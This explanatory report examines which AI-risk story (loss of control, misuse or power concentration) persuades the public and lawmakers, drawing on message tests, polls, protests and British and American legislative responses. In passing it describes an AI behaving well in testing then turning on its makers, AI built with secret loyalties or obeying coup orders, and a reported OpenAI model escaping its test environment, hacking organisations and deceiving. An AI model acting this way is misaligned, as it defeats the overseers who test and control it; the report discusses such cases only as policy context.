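# Which AI Risk Story Moves the Public and Policymakers: Loss of Control, Misuse or Power Concentration?

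## What are the competing stories, and who tells which?

Public campaigns to restrain advanced artificial intelligence grew rapidly in 2023, when leading researchers and company heads began signing warnings about the technology they were building. The campaigners broadly agree that companies are developing powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. They disagree over framing, meaning which danger to stress and in what words.

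The competing stories center on three dangers. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, with human extinction as the worst case. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Power concentration means AI giving a few companies, officials or states lasting control over everyone else. Some campaigners open instead with everyday harms such as lost jobs, damage to children and higher power bills.

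People outside the movement divide the subject in much the same way. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), an American message test, groups future dangers under the same three headings. Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, named two of them, loss of control and power concentration, when he listed the ways AI could go very badly.

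### Three dangers and where they meet

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk. The first is an abrupt takeover by AI. A system with aims its makers never intended might behave well during testing, then turn on them once it runs enough computers and machinery to do without them. The second is misuse, for which the paper gives cyberattacks and new biological weapons as examples. A terrorist cell with no trained virologist, for instance, might get an AI system to talk it through making a virus.

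Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a power concentration scenario in which tension with a rival power is rising and a government hurries to replace its soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help a coup.

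That coup is power concentration, and it is also misuse because somebody plans it. It can also end in loss of control. Forethought, a research group, allows that plotters might use AI systems with hidden aims they haven't noticed, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AI. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *AI-enabled coups*, gives a reason to expect this: the plotter has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and cannot easily have other people monitor it.

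Kulveit and colleagues add a slower path that requires no plotter or rebellion. Firms and governments hand work to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. People lose their wages, and then the influence that their labour and spending gave them. Power passes to AI systems rather than to a small group of humans, and they think extinction could follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this path as gradual loss of control, but an early step is job loss, which most pollsters would count as an everyday harm. Survey results on which danger frightens people most therefore depend partly on how the question writers defined the categories.

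### What the open letters chose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The letter included nearly every story: propaganda, automated jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and unelected technology leaders making decisions for everyone.

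Two months later the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach, publishing a single sentence that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared engineered viruses could sign it as readily as someone who feared losing control of AI.

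In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The demand comes from the loss-of-control story, but the preamble also mentioned economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described another declaration, which has headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all endorsed it. The newspaper noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

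### Four things a message can change

A campaign can win endorsements without increasing worry, salience, willingness to act or official action. Worry means that people tell pollsters AI frightens them. Salience is how highly they rank AI among important problems, and someone can worry about AI but still vote based on rents. Willingness to act is readiness to sign, write, protest or vote over the issue. Official action is what legislators and governments do in response.

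Surveys had found that about four in five people were concerned about AI. But when a volunteer with PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, had a first meeting with an Australian politician's staff, the staff said that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer, who describes the meeting in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, left "confused and demoralised" and concluded that people can be concerned about AI without contacting their politicians about it.

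Engagious found that respondents favoured six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for a policy does not require worry. Officials can also hold a view for years without acting on it, which complicates any claim to have persuaded them.

### The case for saying it plainly

ControlAI, a nonprofit that started in Britain, tries to persuade legislators to help prevent superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) argues that this would take national bans and international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, backed by inspections and sanctions. In its view, countries will accept such measures only if they take the danger at least as seriously as nuclear war, and most lawmakers have never heard of it. The staff therefore write to every lawmaker, explain the extinction risk without softening it, and ask for public support. The group counts more than 110 British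 lawmakers as supporters. It also gives constituents tools for writing to their representatives and pays YouTube creators to cover the subject. By this reasoning, a gentler message fails even if lawmakers like it, because being convinced about deepfakes gives them no reason to back a treaty on superintelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, gives the same advice for a different reason. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the title states their thesis. Before the book came out, he argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if someone seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, the audience learns to treat that belief as shameful. He recalls a dinner where the boldest warning the other guests dared to give an elected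 official was that AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he describes as little more than a duty to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law, but Soares thought it was already too mild to make sense. He wrote that people who really believed everyone was about to die would not ask for annual paperwork, and that politicians can tell when something is "fishy". He noted that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a matter of competition with China and protection for big incumbents, as though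 no one had raised the risk of extinction.

Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings. His newer evidence is the book's reception. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly. Their praise carries some weight because they were not natural allies, and the friend admitted to some surprise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public. The endorsements suggest the subject had become respectable, but as the friend also pointed out, they are little evidence of whether a blunter bill would have passed in 2024.

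Soares argues that speakers should name whatever they think is the main problem, which is a narrower rule than "always lead with extinction". He considers it cowardly to talk about terrorists and bioweapons when one is more worried about superintelligence. By his rule, someone who fears bioweapons most could say the same things without being cowardly. One commenter who rejects the book's thesis agreed with him on this basis. Another objected that treating a contentious belief as obvious irritates people and makes it harder for them to say what is bothering them.

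None of these groups leads with misuse. They mostly mention it as an example for people who might find the other risks too strange.

### PauseAI and the width of the tent

PauseAI spreads the same extinction message through street protests. In the post that drew the Australian comments, it argued that a civic movement makes every other attempt to govern AI more likely to succeed, and that hardly anyone was building one. Two people took part in its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK.

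Protest organisers have found it difficult to decide whom to march with. *Joseph Miller's quick takes* describes planning a joint protest between PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a newer British group that concentrates on present harms. Most people Miller knew in AI safety liked broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings once they met partners who did not emphasise extinction. He compromised by sharing the protest but keeping a separate name, sign-up page and list of demands. By late 2026 the two groups were also holding separate events. PauseAI UK held a March Against AI Extinction on 21 November, and two weeks later Pull the Plug joined the climate group Extinction Rebellion for a March Against the Machines. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about a thousand people attended the first march and hundreds attended the second.

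A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The branch keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists, and steers conversations about data centres back to extinction. A reader replied that the British branch didn't seem to do this.

Another commenter passed on a harsher worry, that amateurs who build political support tend to lose control of it to professionals. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railroads, but by this account the railroads ended up using it against competitors. AI companies might likewise get their own "safety research" exempted from a global ban. PauseAI replied that a precise demand, trained members and independence from political parties make a movement hard to co-opt. Critics of the objection added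 that it applies to nearly any attempt at regulation, and that doing nothing lets the AI race continue.

### The case for jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation, which marketing professionals set up to work on AI safety, thinks the others lead with the wrong message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages built around existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and proposes three psychological reasons: people push away thoughts of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, so a danger that depends on rapid improvement feels remote, and they can't connect extinction to their own lives. A mother can more easily make that connection when she hears that a chatbot has become her son's closest friend. In *On the Razor's Edge*, also from Seismic, its founder Sander Volten says people come to care through the subjects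 of children, relationships, jobs and mental health.

This argument is about what moves people to act, so someone can accept it and still believe everything in Soares's book. Its premise was easier to defend in November 2025 than a year later. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into companies' systems and laboratory employees had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. But people encountered the message, the hacking and the insiders' warnings at the same time, so we can't tell from the surge which of them caused it.

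Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, takes a position between these two. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, it agreed that AI's risks feel too abstract and that people need stories about human beings. But it wanted campaigners to connect those stories to the larger danger, so that a Hollywood writers' strike, a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match and an insider's warning about extinction all become part of one cause.

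### The case from power

Writers who stress power concentration start from the point that even dictators have long needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who can refuse to obey. Forethought argues that advanced AI removes this restraint in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which each generation would pass on to the next. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or break into a state's military machines.

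Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the economic version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states build schools and courts because productive citizens pay taxes and discontented ones can threaten the government. A state that relies on oil income needs its people less and often neglects them. Income from AI could have the same effect on every state and company that receives it, and on a larger scale, because AI can also replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still needs.

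Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that the resource curse is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths were still at 109. The political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote explain such differences by how threatened rulers felt, which implies that people need to keep the ability to threaten their rulers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the related work on gradual disempowerment on different grounds, objecting that these scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power.

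These papers are long and written for specialists, while the popular version of the story is shorter and angrier. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* attacks "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to walk out on 20 October 2026 in defence of "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". Its web page set laboratory employees' warnings of extinction beside complaints about jobs, climate and surveillance, and its photographs showed protesters with signs against AI oligarchs. Companies can use the same story. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* warns that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and concludes that many more people should have access to AI.

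### Where the camps part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. ControlAI and MIRI are relying on people to believe a blunt warning and then act on it. Seismic is relying on everyday harms to prompt more action, and on that action extending to other AI risks. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children may not go on to support a ban on superintelligence, and the Australian estimate suggests that many recruits don't make that shift on their own.

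The camps also disagree about what influences officials. If legislators respond to hearing the truth in a private meeting, a small staff with a clear message can achieve a lot without a mass movement. If they respond mainly to voters, it matters more which story gets voters to write to them. This disagreement is central to the argument over SB 1047, and one vetoed bill cannot settle it. People also dispute whether some messages do harm, since critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present injuries or advertises the companies' products.

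The hardest disagreement to resolve is about remedies. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay addressed to people in AI safety, argues that the same actors are responsible for existential and everyday harms and that broadly the same measures would reduce both, so campaigners lose little by joining forces. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely, especially where controlling AI conflicts with distributing power over it. Putting all frontier AI under a single government project might make a runaway system easier to stop, but it would also put the means of a coup in one place. Forethought advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary. Drago and Laine want to make the world more resilient to catastrophe, partly so that fear of catastrophe stops driving demands for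 central control. They think people who have learned to fear only runaway AI could end up asking for the wrong protection.

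## Which story moves the public?

Campaigners deciding which danger to stress can draw on three message tests. The Seismic Foundation asked Americans to choose between messages, Social Change Lab measured whether British adults would act after reading a text, and Engagious watched small groups of Americans react to a script. Extinction came last in the first two tests, but in the third, listeners who had dismissed talk of catastrophe took it seriously once they heard about a real event.

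### Picking the best and worst message

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

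Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. Suppose a message about lost jobs appears 100 times, and people pick it as best 40 times and worst 15 times. Its score is 40 minus 15, or +25. A negative score means people picked the message as worst more often than best. The method stops people from calling everything very important, which they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time.

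The scores are only relative. Respondents pick one best and one worst message on every screen, so the points cancel out across the whole set, and some messages must finish below zero however good they all are. One theme would rank first and another last whether all 18 messages could get someone to sign a petition or none could. A low score therefore can't show that a message fails to move people, let alone that it repels them. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk messaging "ineffective" with the general public, but they showed only that most Americans preferred the other messages tested.

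Each theme was also represented by only three sentences, so a single sentence could shift its average. One about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better extinction message might similarly have raised the average for existential risk, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than wording style. Responses also varied somewhat by age and politics. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24.

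### Reading about a harm, then deciding whether to act

Social Change Lab wanted to measure action more directly. It described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants. Its trial, published in March 2026, randomised 3,467 British adults, covered eleven harms and followed a preregistered analysis plan. It also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed.

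According to summaries that advocates have circulated, environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. These are index points, not percentages of readers who were willing to act.

The same summaries report that the text on warfare with AI left readers more worried about extinction than the text on extinction did. This may be because a story about war shows readers how the deaths would happen, while a bare warning that AI could kill everyone leaves them to work that out. If the result holds up, campaigners who fear loss of control might do well to start with weapons. But greater worry doesn't show that readers of the warfare text took more action.

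Participants who felt angry were more likely to act, while anxiety made no such difference, so the rise in anger about AI is more interesting than the usual figures on worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

### Why jobs win one test and lag in the other

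In the British trial, job loss was the first harm people raised unprompted, but messages about it were far from the most effective at getting them to act. Seismic's own focus groups suggest why. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks that way could choose the jobs message as the most compelling every time and still never write to a politician.

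The lists of harms also differed. Seismic had no environmental theme, so the harm that came first in Britain was not tested in America. The British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions, which is close to the theme that came second in America. Trippenbach and colleagues also think inflation and living costs made jobs feel especially urgent to Americans that autumn. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test the same list in both countries with both methods.

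### When a real event replaces a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script they respond to well or badly. This script opened with everyday harms such as jobs, data centres and damage to children, then covered future catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules.

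In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants in the second round had never heard of it. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

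Engagious calls the effect sizable but doesn't quantify it, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which got a much better response. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The incident probably accounts for much of the effect, but the groups provide no measure of how much.

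The result complicates Seismic's case against extinction messages. Seismic argues that people ignore the danger because it resembles nothing in their experience, but a real incident gives them something at least partly comparable. By the end, conservatives grudgingly accepted government rules, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Engagious did not test whether anyone on either side took any action afterward.

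In a larger experiment, concrete messages also worked better than abstract ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that relied on statistics. Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and that difference explained the extra concern. Like most studies of exposure, this one measured feelings rather than behaviour.

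Internet searches are a rough measure of public interest outside experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letters and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches reflect curiosity more than commitment, and these figures predate the September 2026 surge of interest in extinction.

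### The comparison nobody made

None of the three tests compared loss of control, misuse and power concentration with one another. Seismic tested extinction and one kind of misuse, weapons of mass destruction. Its closest theme to power concentration was inequality, but people can object to a widening income gap without fearing that a few companies or officials will gain lasting control. The widely quoted scores from the British trial don't include power concentration either, although Social Change Lab's proposal had listed surveillance among the harms it might test. Engagious presented all three dangers one after another in its script and did not compare them.

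The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. This puts misuse ahead of loss of control, but the question doesn't separate misuse from power concentration, since a respondent who feared a president with an army of robots would presumably have chosen humans too.

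Most polling evidence on power concentration comes from questions about trust. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. In Britain, 84% worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. Such distrust might make people receptive to a warning about concentrated power, but it might equally mean that they think executives are careless or greedy. It is also weak evidence of whether they would act.

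### What people say they fear

Worry about AI catastrophe was widespread by autumn 2026. A Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity.

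Everyday harms worried people about as much as loss of control. In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could give both answers, whereas Seismic made its respondents choose. One Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

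Other polls also found widespread worry about AI's effect on jobs. Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 56% of American voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten Britons expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and half expected its effects to be worse than those of a normal recession. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes toward AI had been improving but became less positive in 2026. The change was sharpest among young adults, who also became more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs.

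These figures depend heavily on the question asked. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The 9% is far below Quinnipiac's 73% partly because the polls covered different countries and years, but also because the tasks were very different. Many people who say they are worried when a pollster mentions AI would not have thought of it themselves.

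Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, including 37% in a recent Pew Research Center survey. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the size of the gap varied with the wording.

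Two questions about daily life show a similar pattern, with one result that looks clearly negative about AI and another that is close to a tie. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good, almost the same as in March. In the Fox News poll, taken in April, 38% of voters thought AI hurt people's daily lives, 33% thought it helped, and 29% gave neither answer.

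Support for regulation also depends on the alternative offered. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, a smaller majority, 59%, chose strict regulation.

People can also think a danger likely without fearing it much. In the first results of Americans On AI, a new tracking survey conducted by NORC at the University of Chicago, 77% said that AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend was already happening or likely to happen, and 71% said the same about AI being used to build weapons of mass destruction. By this measure, unintended behaviour comes slightly ahead of misuse, the reverse of Quinnipiac's result. But unintended behaviour covers everything from a chatbot's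 strange reply to a machine takeover.

Sponsors influence results mainly by choosing the questions and messages. Seismic, which campaigns on everyday harms, wrote the extinction messages that lost to messages about those harms. Engagious tested its safety script against a "techno-optimistic" one whose promises about health and food many participants found hard to believe, and a stronger opposing script might have done better. The finding that people are highly worried is fairly secure, because universities and news organisations with no such campaign also report it. The ranking of messages depends much more on research by groups that want to mobilise people.

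### Is fear of losing control fading?

The claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years is too doubtful to support an argument about messaging. Some advocates of everyday messages make this claim and credit it to Seismic's five-country survey. Seismic did the fieldwork in June 2025, so a two-year fall must rest on a comparison with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or sampled different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same survey among their sources, describe worry about loss of control as steady at around 60%.

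More recent polls suggest that worry has grown, at least in some groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and its latest American poll, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after the September warnings.

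The partisan split in America is fairly new. In late 2024, Rutgers found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, both Democrats and Republicans were concerned about the speed of development. Still, if a message works on the average American, that may increasingly be because it works on Democrats.

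### What people actually did

In February 2026, about 300 people joined a PauseAI march in London, the group's largest protest up to then. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Advocates of messages about everyday concerns have used the contrast to argue that warnings about extinction don't mobilise people.

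The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes a minute and joining a march can take a day. Residents fighting a data centre also have a specific project that local officials can stop, whereas people marching against extinction are asking for international agreements. That advantage may have helped the local campaigns as much as their message did.

The gap had also narrowed by the end of the year, after PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September and its larger march in November. Campaigning about data centres was drawing support in Britain too. Pownall's parliamentary petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, opened on 26 October, passed 10,000 signatures within three days and had 28,882 by late November. It listed harm to wildlife, water, energy and local communities, close to the theme that had topped Social Change Lab's trial.

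The American campaigns are much larger. Campaigners count more than 800 community groups in 49 states organising against data centres. They say local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most Americans oppose building more.

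That opposition reached the ballot on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. They were voting on where companies could build, and someone who opposes a data centre in their town may not object to the same company building it elsewhere and using it to train a more powerful AI system.

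## Which story moves policymakers?

Voters can block a data centre themselves, but only legislators and governments can write rules for advanced AI. The message tests covered only the public, so the evidence about officials comes from campaigns and events, which are harder to interpret. The two best-documented cases, ControlAI's private briefings in Britain and warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026, both concern loss of control. Both got politicians to speak up, but neither had led to a binding law by December 2026.

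### Briefing British lawmakers one by one

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign.

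These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community. Some ControlAI staff founded that group, which collaborates with ControlAI. The evaluators disclose this conflict of interest, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That conclusion deserves more suspicion than the count of signatures, which anyone can check against the names listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

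The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won supporters about twice as fast, on a subject few politicians had heard of. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which started in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a motion calling for a climate law. The motion committed them to very little, but about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI has no comparable result, despite how quickly it recruited parliamentarians.

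ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them. The briefings evidently produced most of the signatures, which supports the view that a small staff can win over legislators without a mass movement. But politicians who agree to meet an unfamiliar group are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the invitation, so the success rate in meetings doesn't show that half of Parliament would sign.

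It also can't show that extinction was the best story to tell, because nobody briefed a similar group of politicians about engineered viruses, job losses or the power of technology companies. The statement also makes more than one argument. It cites warnings of extinction from experts and executives, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP could sign it out of concern for national security, or to hold ministers to their promise, without expecting AI to kill everyone.

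Most signatories are backbenchers, who don't set government policy. The evaluators found that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The campaign's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, also proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when the evaluators published their assessment.

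### From signatures to bills

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work on precursors to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. In his speech, Sobel described superintelligence as a rogue power inside Britain's data centres and urged colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He presented loss of control as a threat to national sovereignty.

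Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government rejected the bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made training a leading model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk lawsuits from copyright owners but are not banned outright from training.

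Burnham did promise to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and to develop a global code. This partly matches what the letter asked for, but he made the promise after the September warnings had made AI a major news story, so ControlAI can't confidently claim credit for it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also secured a debate in the Commons chamber for 19 November. His case relied heavily on recent events, including AI agents hacking government systems.

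British politicians have other reasons to want a law. In the same month as Sobel's bill, Parliament's human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation because existing law could not deal with threats to rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

ControlAI has used the same approach in North America. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These numbers measure effort and access, not how many members of Congress changed their minds.

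### The September 2026 warnings

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He gave up his equity to leave. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

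Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their proposals varied widely:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that humans could use to stop an AI system.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.
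- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, said they would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz now pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". In 2024 he had discussed AI regulation largely in terms of competition with China. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, was more guarded, saying that AI needed to flourish and asking for deliberate policymaking.

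Speaking anonymously, a senior Democrat who was the ranking member of a committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare their own staff from studying AI at length. So a warning can add to the pressure for a response even when it fails to persuade an official, though a committee is a much smaller step than a ban.

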